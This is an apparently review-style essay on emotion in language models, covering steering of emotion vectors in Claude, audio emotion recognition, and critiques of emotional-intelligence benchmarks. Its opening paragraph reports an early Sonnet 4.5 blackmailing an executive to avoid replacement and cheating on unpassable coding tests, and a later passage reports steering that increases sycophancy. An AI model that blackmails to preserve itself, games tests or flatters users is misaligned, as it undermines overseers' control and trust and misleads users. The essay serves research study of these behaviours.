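Sofroniew and colleagues tested what the vectors do by adding them to the model's activations as it worked, or subtracting them, a technique called steering. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a company learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, and in 72% when the "desperate" vector was slightly strengthened. It never did so when "desperate" was weakened or "calm" was strengthened. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at its weakest setting to about 70% at its strongest. In one of these runs, the model cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its writing.

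The experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, are closer to ordinary emotional skill. Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint them. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a specific, dated painting. With "loving" strengthened, it praised the person's "extraordinary intuition" and told them not to fear their gift. The steered reply picked up the fear and answered it warmly, but it was much the worse reply. (Training a model to be warmer can have a similar cost in accuracy.)

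These results concern the model's own behavior and are not evidence of how well it reads users. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets are nearly at right angles, so the model can represent a frightened user and a calm reply at the same time. Neither set is reserved for the user or the assistant, and the same directions appeared when the speakers were labeled "Person 1" and "Person 2".

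The model's emotion scores also shift from the user's emotion toward that of the reply just before it answers. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a good reply, such as one from a user who plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. Scores at the end of the user's message correlated only .11 with scores at the token just before the reply. The later scores predicted the tone of the reply better, with a correlation of .87 compared with .59 for the earlier ones. The "loving" score rose just before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood.

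Other studies examine either how a model reads emotion or how it expresses it. Reichman and colleagues trained a module that changes which emotion a model perceives in a text while preserving the meaning. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced the neurons and attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that produce emotion in a model's writing. Controlling them set the tone of the output more accurately than prompting did.

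In the Claude study, Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories that define the emotion vectors, so the "afraid" vector captures what the model associates with fear, and nobody compared the scores with what real users felt. The scores also follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no sign of a steady record of anyone's mood. They tried to build a detector for hidden emotions. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of test dialogues in which a character hid their feelings, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they did not trust it. There is no good evidence yet that the model keeps track of distress a user hides, though it might still recall the relevant lines from earlier in the conversation when it needs them.

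The study also found that the finished model's emotion scores correlated .83 with the pretrained model's on neutral questions and .67 on emotionally charged ones, so most of the structure was already there after pretraining. Later training mainly shifted the balance toward subdued states such as "reflective" and "gloomy" and away from "playful" and "enthusiastic". In one test message, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The pretrained model replied that it was honored by the user's trust before raising a concern, while the finished model called the isolation a warning sign. The pretrained model seems to have recognized the problem too, and training changed how directly the reply addressed it.

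### What voices and faces add

Someone can say "I'm fine" brightly and quickly, or slowly after a sigh. A voice assistant that converts speech to text and works only from the transcript loses the tone, loudness, speed and pauses, and usually the sigh. Newer models take in the sound directly, so this information is available to them, but they don't necessarily use it.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize emotion from the voice or only from the words. In one part, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models overall, correctly named the emotion from the audio in 34.9% of cases. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 16.9%, which suggests that the model picked up some emotion from the voice. When words and voice agreed,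 it scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and 40.2% with the audio added, so the voice contributed very little. On sarcastic and ironic speech, in which the words contradict the voice, it scored 42.6% with both transcript and audio, compared with 39% for always giving the most common answer. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it scored 15.7%, barely above the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

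Dedicated emotion recognizers also have trouble when tone and words conflict. In one example from *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026), a soldier records a loving message to his parents before a suicide mission, in a voice that trembles with terror. Mainstream systems lost accuracy on such clips, although most of them did well on the standard collections. Scores on the standard collections probably overstate how much these systems can hear, since in many of the collections the words or an actor's exaggerated delivery make the emotion easy to identify.

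By August 2026, developers were using audio models to judge other voice assistants. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested whether those judges used tone of voice. The researchers synthesized the same sentence in two emotional tones and wrote a reply to suit each, so that only the voice could show which reply was right. Gemini, GPT and open models all proved fragile, in different ways. Most revealingly, some judges could name the emotion when asked, and could choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing, but still chose wrongly when they had to choose from the audio.

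The median person who took the same test chose correctly on 63% of single sentences, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Either synthetic voices carry emotion poorly or a single sentence is too little for anyone to judge by. In longer conversations, where listeners had to work out when and why the user had become frustrated, people scored between 88% and 94%, while the models remained especially unreliable. People apparently gained more from the context than the models did, and a voice assistant normally has that context.

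Images add faces, posture and surroundings, along with the ambiguity that Barrett and colleagues documented. Researchers have only recently begun to study the internals of models that take pictures. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applied the vector technique to six emotions, partly using face photographs from RAF-DB and AffectNet. The labels in such collections generally record viewers' impressions, so a vector built from them, or a recognition tool like those LAION released in 2025, may reflect only how people describe faces.

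### Training the skill directly

Developers can train emotional skill directly instead of relying on what a model picks up in pretraining. In *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (January 2026), Sreedar, Pillay and Patade tried this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, play both therapist and client in invented conversations, then turn the conversations into 3,013 multiple-choice questions with written explanations. Each question asked either what someone felt and why, or how best to respond. The four models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the training could run on ordinary hardware.

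They tested the models on EmoBench, an existing multiple-choice test, and scored understanding (what someone feels and why) separately from awareness (how to respond).

| Model | Understanding, before → after | Awareness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5% → 15.5% | 40.5% → 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% → 21.5% | 13.0% → 60.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 19.0% → 18.0% | 56.5% → 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% → 29.0% | 68.0% → 68.5% |

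The abstract gives slightly different final scores for Mistral, 20.5% and 60.0%. On either set of figures, the two weakest models improved a lot and the other two hardly changed. Neither of the improved models caught up with Qwen's starting scores. Llama's starting score on awareness, 13%, is about half what random guessing would get on four-option questions, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Sreedar and colleagues report that the training made models stick to the required answer format more reliably. That probably explains some of the gain, and it's hard to say how much comes from better reasoning about emotion.

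Another weakness of the invented data is that GPT-OSS-20B both wrote the situations and chose the correct answers. The researchers checked 50 items by hand and found that in some, another option fit as well as the official one. They then improved the prompts and filters, but a model trained on the remaining questions still learns another model's judgments about people.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so something has to supply the reward. In *EmoS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a grader for spoken conversation that could do this. They based its standards on the four-branch model and divided the branches into ten tasks, such as noticing that a user sounds hesitant while announcing a firm decision. The grader listens to an exchange and rates the reply from 1 (unusable) to 4 (excellent). GPT-4o-Audio, a general-purpose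 model, matched the reference grade in 52.6% of cases.

For training, DeepSeek-R1 wrote user messages, each with four replies of graded quality, and a speech synthesizer read them aloud, producing about 383 hours of audio. EmoS first learned from these examples. In the reinforcement stage, it graded replies and explained its grades, and was rewarded for matching the reference grade and for sound reasoning. It reached 83.8%, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to human level. They also tested it on 531 exchanges from YouTube videos, but kept only those on which at least three of four annotators agreed. This makes the answers more trustworthy but removes many of the cases in which emotion is hardest to judge.

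EmoS grades individual replies, so a developer could use it to train a voice assistant by having the assistant produce several replies and rewarding the one with the highest grade. For training on whole conversations, a second language model could play the user, with a private mood that changes as the assistant responds. If the reward depended on the user's mood at the end, the assistant could be rewarded for an early question that helped later, which ratings of single replies do not allow. But the simulated user's mood would be a language model's prediction. An assistant could become very good at cheering up that simulated user, who can hide only what the second model has thought of, and still misread a real person.

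### The proposal to give AI emotion-like states

Some researchers want to go further and build emotion into AI systems. In their survey, Li and colleagues define "artificial emotion" as integrating emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions. They do not claim that the system would feel anything. An emotional signal could help it decide what to remember, what to attend to and which goal to put first. In one system they describe, memories with a strong emotional charge fade more slowly. The system was 51.1% accurate on a task that used video clips, compared with 46.1% for a version without the signal. They also discuss robots that move more cautiously as their batteries run down, which they liken to anxiety.

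These gains are modest, and a critic could call the mechanisms priority settings with an emotional name. Li and colleagues include objections like this, along with an experiment in which users rated an apologetic, expressive robot as more personable, though it took much longer to finish an assembly task. They also report the worry that such machines mislead people into believing someone is there. The claim that emotion-like states would help a system understand users is harder to assess. The steering experiments on Claude show that these states can change what a model does, but the "loving" state made Claude's response to the frightened painter worse, and the experiments don't show that it made Claude better at telling what the painter felt.

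## Right answers and scores on fixed-answer tests of emotion

A fixed-answer test describes a situation, offers a list of answers and compares the test-taker's choice with a key. These tests are cheap to run, and because psychologists had already built several for people, language models and people can be compared directly. Models score far above the average person on some of them and well below on others. Interpreting either result requires knowing where the key came from and which people took the test.

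### Where the key comes from

Test makers can base the right answer on a majority vote, expert judgment, a theory of emotion or the report of the person who felt the emotion, but any of these can be wrong.

A majority vote records what most people assume, which is that a person will react in the usual way. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *EmoBench* that older test collections link losing something with sadness, although whether a man minds losing a shirt depends on what the shirt meant to him. Paech (2023), who made the first version of the EQ-Bench test, criticized an earlier test for taking its answers from a crowd.

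Experts may think harder than a crowd, but their answers can still reflect their own habits. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reproduces an item from the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), whose answer key comes from experts. Surbhi starts a job where nobody is particularly friendly. His options are to have fun with his own friends after work, concentrate on doing the job well, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. The experts presumably chose talking to people, which is sensible advice. But in an office where colleagues take months to warm to a newcomer, concentrating on his work and waiting might serve him better.

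The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) takes its answer key from appraisal theory. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses among joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Relief is the obvious answer, and appraisal theory links it to the end of something unpleasant. This scoring risks being circular, because someone who knows the theory will do well even where it describes people badly, and language models have presumably read a great deal of psychology.

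Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can ask him how he feels. Real people can report their own feelings, and Lubrano and colleagues used such reports as ground truth by having participants label their own moods while they talked to a model. But people may misread or hide their feelings, and their reports also depend on which words they can choose from. In an item from another test that Schlegel and colleagues used, Rachel hears her favorite band play her favorite song, and the possible answers include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness", which even someone in Rachel's position might struggle to choose between.

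The answer key often comes from people who label the emotions of strangers in pictures, recordings or text. Montag and colleagues call the resulting errors the Emotion Labeling Problem and describe several ways they arise. A labeler may write "anger" for someone who feels and shows disgust, or "joy" for someone who feels joy but shows a half-neutral face. Or someone may feel one emotion, show a mixture of two, and receive the label of a third. Labelers also make random slips. Evidence suggests that faces often don't match feelings, which makes all these errors more likely.

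One remedy is to label the behavior rather than the emotion, for example "wide-eyed" instead of "afraid". Montag and colleagues object that a machine would then learn about behavior and nothing about emotion. They suggest tracing the events that caused the feeling, or studying the metaphors people use, which takes a lot of text from each person. Wrong labels are especially hard to detect when the same kind of labeler labels both the training data and the test. If labelers regularly mistake concentration for anger, a model that learns their mistake will score higher for repeating it.

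### The noise ceiling

People often disagree about what someone feels, and their disagreement limits how well any system can score. Suppose that on every item of a test, 60% of people answer "ashamed" and 40% answer "angry". A system that always answers "ashamed" will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. No system can do better, since the only other answer agrees with fewer people. This limit is the noise ceiling:

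noise ceiling = the average, over all items, of the share of people who give the most common answer

If people split 60/40 on half the items and 90/10 on the other half, the ceiling is (60 + 90) ÷ 2 = 75%. People usually score below the ceiling. On an item where 60% answer "ashamed" and 40% answer "angry", two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Although 60% looks like a low score, a system that achieves it on such items matches a random person's answer more often than another person would.

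If the key is the majority answer of a large crowd, the same system scores 100%, but that score measures agreement with the majority. The 40% who answered "angry" are marked wrong, even though they may have read the situation perfectly well.

Small panels add another error. If three people label each 60/40 item and the majority wins, the key will be "angry", the minority view, whenever at least two of the three hold it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%, so a system that always gave the more popular answer would match the key on only 65% of items. With 25 labelers per item, it would match about 85%.

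Published ceilings are higher than this, partly because test makers tend to drop or rewrite ambiguous items. On the Chinese version of EmoSBench, the test for the spoken-conversation grader EmoS, people matched the reference grade 87.2% of the time, with agreement ranging from 84% on the hardest of the ten tasks to 92% on the easiest. A model that scored 84% overall on that version would be about 3 points below people, though 16 points below a perfect score.

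Disagreement among people explains much less of the models' errors on CHIARO. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) introduced this test, in which each sentence involves two people and the test-taker picks one of five emotions for each person. The researchers filtered the options by whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, which presumably keeps a model from scoring just by telling good moods from bad. The score, macro-F1, averages performance across emotions so that rare ones count as much as common ones. GPT-5.5 scored highest of seven models with 67.3, roughly 26 points below human agreement, so human agreement must have been around 93. If that is a fair ceiling, disagreement among people accounts for about 7 of the 33 points the model lost.

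### Six models on five tests made for people

Schlegel and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In December 2024 and January 2025 they gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

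| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its likely cause | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions that best fit a longer episode | Typical cues for each emotion | 85% | 67% |
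| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts they would have in a situation at work | Research on helpful and harmful coping | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What they would do about another person's emotion at work | Conflict-management theory | 75% | 45% |

The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. The strongest, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 84%, more than two standard deviations above the human average. All six models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

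Still, the 25-point gap exaggerates the models' advantage, mainly because of the two GECo tests, which have the largest gaps at 30 points each. In one GECo Regulation item, a boss complains that the test-taker neglected other projects while completing a very important one. The test-taker picks the two of four thoughts that best reflect what they would think. One option is to recall the client's praise, and another is that the boss is always unfair and quitting might be wise. A person who honestly picks the thought about quitting loses marks. A model has no boss or past reactions to draw on, so it can only pick the thoughts that look healthy.

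The scoring makes the human result look even less informative. Each item has two helpful thoughts and two harmful ones. Choosing both helpful thoughts earns 1 point, one of each earns half a point, and both harmful ones earn nothing. Of the six possible pairs, one earns 1 point, four earn half a point and one earns nothing, so random guessing averages 50%. The people scored 56%. They probably reported what they would actually think, since it's unlikely that they knew almost nothing about coping. On the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, where test-takers judge someone else's feelings and this confusion does not arise, the gap is 18 points.

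The size of the models' lead also depends on the comparison group. Australian undergraduates took the STEM and STEU, and students and university staff with an average age of about 22 took the GECo tests. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same tests, two of them in short versions, to British and American adults whose average age was between 35 and 40, depending on the test. These adults averaged 62% overall. They scored 69% on the short STEM, compared with the undergraduates' 52% on the full test, though some of that difference may come from which items the short version kept. Even so, the models were clearly better than the average adult at interpreting written descriptions of emotional situations.

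#### A model as test writer

A model could solve a test by recognizing familiar answers, so Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests. After it had solved each test, they gave it the correct answers to the items it had missed and asked it, in a single prompt, to write new items with an answer key. Across five studies, 467 people each took both versions of one test. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, a statistically equivalent result.

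The match is less close on individual tests. People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM and 69% on the original, so the new version was far too easy. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 47% on the new version and 68% on the original. The overall averages were nearly equal partly because these differences offset each other. Still, people who did well on an original test also tended to do well on its counterpart, with an average correlation of .46, and they rated the new items about as clear and realistic as the old ones. They sorted ChatGPT-4's situations into slightly fewer groups by content (6.4 on average, compared with 6.9), so its situations were a little less varied.

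To check whether the model had merely paraphrased, a separate group of 434 people rated how similar each new scenario was to each original on a scale from 1 to 7. For 92 of the 105 new scenarios (88%), no original was rated 5 or higher. The most similar pair, rated 6.7, were both about a colleague who gets promoted. ChatGPT-4 evidently did more than reword the originals, though it had just read them and could imitate their clear pattern. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that it can supply a first pool of items but can't replace the trials that remove bad ones.

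They also argue that a model may support people more consistently than a person can, because mood and fatigue keep people from always doing their best. The test scores were consistent, with each model's average varying by only 1 to 3 points over ten attempts. But choosing from a list requires no patience, and the study did not test whether a model stays as perceptive forty messages into a conversation.

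#### Why the two comparisons disagree

GPT-5.5 trails people by 26 points on CHIARO, while much weaker models beat people by 25 points on Schlegel and colleagues' five tests, largely because the people were doing different things. CHIARO's human score measures how well the people labeling the sentences agreed, and the answer key was based on their labels, which gives them an advantage over models. The students who took the five tests had no such advantage, because the right answers came from experts or theories. Neither human score measures how well people read the feelings of someone they are talking to.

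### EmoBench and the first EQ-Bench

Sabour and colleagues wrote EmoBench specifically for language models. It has 400 questions in English and Chinese, half on understanding emotions and half on applying that understanding. The researchers first had GPT-4 write the scenarios, but these named the emotions outright and took little thought to answer. So they wrote the scenarios themselves, using GPT-4's output as inspiration.

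Many of the understanding items reverse a familiar pattern. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "Full", and a student receives an F on a hard test. The student feels pride, but the models tended to answer disappointment. In another, Susan gets a job offer after many rejections and bursts into tears just as her mother walks in. The models tended to answer that the mother feels delight at the news, which she has not heard yet.

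To score on an understanding question, a model must choose both the right emotion and the right cause. Random guessing gets both right 2.6% of the time. GPT-4, the best model of early 2024, scored 59.8% in English and 54.1% in Chinese, but only about 50% on the English items that required taking another person's perspective. In the application half, a model picks the best thing to say or do, and GPT-4 got about 75% right, against 24% for guessing. Because models tend to favor certain positions in a list, the researchers presented the options in four different orders. For each order, they asked the question five times and took the most frequent answer, then averaged the results across the orders.

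For the application questions, four of the researchers each divided one point among the options in quarter-point steps. Someone who found A and B plausible but preferred A could give A 0.75 and B 0.25. The option with the highest average counted as the correct answer. If three annotators gave that split and the fourth gave the whole point to B, A would average 0.56 and B 0.44, and a model that chose B would get no credit.

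Such close calls were apparently rare. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.852. Kappa shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance people reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance alone would produce 25% agreement on a four-option question, a kappa of 0.852 means that the annotators agreed about 89% of the time. This is weaker evidence that most questions have an objectively correct answer than Sabour and colleagues take it to be, because two of the four annotators had written or revised the question they were judging. When two options seemed equally good, the team changed one to make it impractical, and they used only situations that every annotator had experienced. This makes the test clean but leaves out many of the situations in which reading emotions is difficult.

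The correct answers also depend on assumptions about manners. In one question, Peter's best friend jokes that their group keeps losing at video games because of him. The models preferred an apology and a promise to improve. Sabour and colleagues thought gentle humor was a better response to a friend's tease, and the options include "I thought it was just a game, not a battle to death". Many people would agree with them, but a friend who knew that Peter was sensitive about his playing might not.

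To compare models with people, the researchers recruited 48 participants, 12 for each combination of language and task, who answered 30 questions each. GPT-4 came close to the average participant, particularly on the application questions, but fell short of the better participants. With so few people in each group, the human average is quite uncertain, and the abstract's phrase "a considerable gap" is a strong description of the result.

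GPT-4's EmoBench scores are out of date, but researchers still use the test. *MICA* (2026), which trained models for long emotional-support conversations, used it in its experiments, as did Sreedar and colleagues in their work on small models. Newer scores for leading models come from *EmoBench-M* (2025), a separate test with 13 kinds of task for models that can take in more than text. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 70.5 on it and GPT-5.2 scored 66.5. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's on EmoBench.

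In the first EQ-Bench, a model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions. The benchmark rescales the four ratings so that they add up to 10. The score is 10 minus the sum of the absolute differences between the rescaled ratings and the reference ratings. In an invented example, two sisters quarrel, and the reference ratings for the younger one are angry 5, hurt 3, guilty 2 and amused 0. A model answers 8, 8, 4 and 0, which adds up to 20 and rescales to 4, 4, 2 and 0. It is off by 1 on anger and 1 on hurt, so it scores 10 − 2 = 8.

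This format has an advantage over picking a single word, because the younger sister can be angry and hurt at once. But rescaling discards the overall strength of the feeling, so ratings of 2, 2, 1 and 0 would get the same 8 as the model's much more intense answer. Paech chose the reference ratings and did not test people for comparison, so nobody knows what an ordinary reader would score.

Scores labelled "EQ-Bench" can come from different tests. The EQ-Bench website lists the original as "Legacy", and its replacement, EQ-Bench 3, has models act out difficult conversations that a language model then grades. *MICA* uses the newer kind, so its results don't measure how well a model would rate the sisters' feelings.

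### Whether these tests measure emotional intelligence

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Language models' scores on the first EQ-Bench, which had only 60 questions, had a .97 correlation with their scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Squaring the correlation shows that 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores across the tested models is shared with MMLU scores. Any variation specific to emotion must be within the other 6%, which also includes random error.

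Paech suggests that both tests may capture aspects of broad intelligence. Lubrano and colleagues are more skeptical, concluding that it is unclear whether EQ-Bench isolates emotional intelligence at all. If it doesn't, a rise in a company's EQ-Bench score may only reflect general improvement in its model.

The correlation between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores is weaker evidence against EQ-Bench than it looks. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 12 because both grow with age, but they are different things. Similarly, language models differ greatly in size and training, and better training may improve both emotional reasoning and knowledge of law. A better check would compare models with nearly equal MMLU scores. If upset people found replies from the models with higher EQ-Bench scores more helpful, EQ-Bench would be measuring something that MMLU does not.

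CHIARO's results show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, scored 66.3, one point below GPT-5.5, a far more capable model from 2026. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.9, so capability matters somewhat, but two years of general progress hardly raised the top score. CHIARO may measure an ability that better training barely improves. Or its labelers may have had particular habits that no model could learn from ordinary text, in which case the plateau reflects the answer key more than the models' abilities.

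The tests made for people have validity problems too. Among the adults in Schlegel and colleagues' studies, scores on one emotional intelligence test correlated only .32 on average with scores on another, and .24 with scores on a vocabulary test. Tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than that. Part of the reason they don't is that most of the tests were short and noisy, which lowers every correlation. Even so, the agreement between tests is too weak for any one of them to be a good guide to a person's general emotional skill, and it would be rash to rely on them to measure a model's.

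Even a valid test of naming emotions would not show how well a model responds to them. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes the ability as split across perception, cognition and interaction. If so, a model that is good at one may not be good at the others.

### Asking a chatbot about itself

Psychologists also measure emotional intelligence with questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements such as "I rarely get upset" describe them. These show how people see themselves, whereas ability tests measure what they can do. In *AI Fakes It*, Freedman describes giving such a questionnaire to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questionnaire is from Six Seconds, an organization that assesses emotional intelligence, and its average score is 100, like that of an IQ test. The three chatbots averaged 93, which would put them above about 32% of people.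 Claude scored highest, with 103. ChatGPT scored 75 for empathy, the lowest score the questionnaire reports.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the ability tests, on which GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku each averaged 79%. The questionnaire is the weaker evidence because Freedman had to reword its answer scale. A 5 meant "accurately describes you or is fully aligned with your programming", and a 3 covered both a neutral answer and being unable to answer. A chatbot that chose 3 because a statement did not apply to it would get the same score as a person who found the statement half true.

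ChatGPT gave itself a 5 for "I rarely get upset" and explained that it was designed to operate without emotional responses. A person's 5 would suggest good control over their feelings, but ChatGPT's meant that it had none to control. Yet its score for navigating emotions was 76, almost the lowest possible, which makes sense only if other items penalized it for lacking feelings.

A person filling in the form can remember some arguments and how they ended. The chatbot had no memory of past users, so its answers reflected how it had been trained to describe itself. Its makers could change that description without changing how well it reads a distressed message. When Freedman asked ChatGPT to explain its low empathy score, it replied that it lacked lived experience. That is a reasonable claim about feeling, but ChatGPT had already seen the score, and a language model can produce a plausible-sounding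 reason for almost any score.

Freedman concludes from a questionnaire on which a chatbot rated itself that people should be extremely cautious about asking AI for personal advice. The caution may be right, but the questionnaire is a poor reason for it, and Sabour and colleagues consider self-report unsuitable for language models.

### Leaked items, multiple choice and culture

High scores may come from memorization, since the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends items are all available online and may well have been in the models' training data. Two results from Schlegel and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. The models did best on GECo Regulation, whose items are copyrighted and which the researchers could not print. Across 105 items, the questions that people found harder were also harder for the models (a correlation of .46), which simply memorizing the answer key would not explain. Neither result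 rules out leakage, since training data can include copyrighted material too. Testing the models on new items written by people and kept offline would be more convincing.

A model can also gain from practice on similar questions without seeing the test. Sreedar and colleagues invented training questions that mirrored EmoBench's structure, and the weaker models' scores jumped. Any developer could do the same to raise a model's EmoBench score. A model's scores after such training are weak evidence of how it would cope with a situation in another form.

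Multiple choice also helps models by including the right answer among the options. Sabour and colleagues read the models' step-by-step reasoning and found that the models mostly weighed the options one by one and seldom followed how the character's feelings changed. People can eliminate options too, so the format does not make the comparison unfair. There is also some evidence that models can do well on open questions. Schlegel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored above the human average when describing how fictional characters would feel.

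The harder problem is that real situations come without a list of options, and the wording of a question can affect how well a model answers. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* tested GPT-3.5 on the STEU in several ways, including with no preparation and after having it evaluate the situation. GPT-3.5 did far better than chance, but its performance depended on the method. A distressed user will not organize a message to suit the model. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that clearly structured tests may miss the ambiguity of natural conversation.

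The five tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and the six models' training data is largely Western. A model can therefore agree with the answer key because both reflect the same customs, yet give poor advice to someone whose family handles anger or grief differently. The same bias affects people's scores, but this makes the comparison fair only for people from the same culture as the test. EmoBench's Chinese version is of limited help because the researchers translated each question and kept the same correct answer. It shows whether a model can reach that answer in Chinese, but not whether people in Beijing and Boston would choose the same reply to Peter's friend.

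## Tests of emotional skill in conversation

In a real conversation, a chatbot has to reply, deal with the person's response and reply again. Three tests are designed to score this skill: EQ-Bench 3 (2025), AttuneBench (May 2026) and FACET (May 2026). AttuneBench and FACET both suggest that the models best at recognizing emotions often don't write the best replies. How far to trust that result depends mostly on who decided what counted as a good reply.

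### How AttuneBench works

AttuneBench leaves the decision to the person in the conversation. Pareto AI, one of the test's makers, calls emotional intelligence "private knowledge", because only that person knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted. Lubrano and colleagues recruited 11 American adults and paid them $20 an hour, plus bonuses, to hold 200 conversations with language models. For an invented participant, Ana, a session would go like this:

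1. Ana rates how strongly she feels each of 20 moods, such as "proud", "nervous" and "ashamed", from 1 to 7.
2. The software picks one of 50 topics at random, say debt, and connects her to one of eight models without telling her which.
3. They talk for at least five exchanges. When her mood shifts, Ana can tag the message with one of the 20 words and a strength from 1 to 7.
4. She rates the 20 moods again and answers questions about the whole conversation, such as whether she wanted to vent or to think through her options.
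5. She goes back over each reply and answers at least ten yes/no questions about it, once for what the model did and once for what she would have preferred. To "Did the model ask a follow-up question?" she might answer "no" and "yes".
6. The model sees her preferences and writes a second version of the reply. Ana writes a third version herself, then compares the three in pairs.

Ana repeats the last two steps for every reply, which is tiring. Participants tended to stop talking soon after reaching the minimum. The median conversation had six exchanges and the longest had 11.

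Eleven newer models then worked through the transcripts one turn at a time, without seeing what came later. At each turn, the model drafted its own reply to Ana, guessed her mood tags and her yes/no answers, and ranked the three versions of the reply as it thought she would, without knowing who wrote each one. At the end, it predicted her final moods and her verdict on the conversation.

Almost all of the score therefore depends on predicting Ana. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) also grades the drafts, but Lubrano and colleagues treat that grade as supplementary and leave it out of the overall score. A model could do well on AttuneBench by being very good at observing other models' conversations.

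### Partial credit and the composite score

AttuneBench scores the mood tags in two ways. The strict score, F1, requires the exact word. It combines precision, the share of the model's tags that Ana also chose, with recall, the share of Ana's tags that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Ana tags a message "nervous" and the model guesses "nervous", "upset" and "guilty", its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5.

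F1 is harsh on near misses, because "nervous" and "jittery" are separate words on the list. The other score gives partial credit, using a published lexicon that rates each word for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation). Each word becomes a point on a flat map, and a guess earns more the closer it lands to Ana's word:

credit = 1 − distance between the two words ÷ largest distance between any two of the 20 words

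In an invented example, "nervous" has a valence of 0.25 and an arousal of 0.80, "scared" has 0.15 and 0.85, and "proud" has 0.85 and 0.60. The largest distance on the map is 0.80. "Scared" is 0.11 away from "nervous" and scores 0.86, while "proud" is 0.63 away and scores 0.21.

The composite score combines three parts:

composite = 100 × (0.24 × emotion + 0.49 × evaluation + 0.27 × whole conversation)

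The Emotion score is the average of the two mood-tag scores. The Evaluation score is the average accuracy on three tasks: identifying what each reply did, what Ana would have preferred it to do, and which of two versions she liked better. The last part covers her final moods, her ratings of the model on the four branches of emotional intelligence, and her answers about the conversation as a whole.

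### What the models scored

The composites ran from 50.1 for Grok 4 to 54.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Six of the 11 models show how the parts differ.

| Model | Composite | Which reply the participant liked better | What the participant wanted the reply to do | Exact mood tags (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.538 | 0.821 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.646 | 0.767 | 0.140 |
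| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 0.450 | 0.817 | 0.106 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.517 | 0.827 | 0.137 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.461 | 0.779 | 0.135 |

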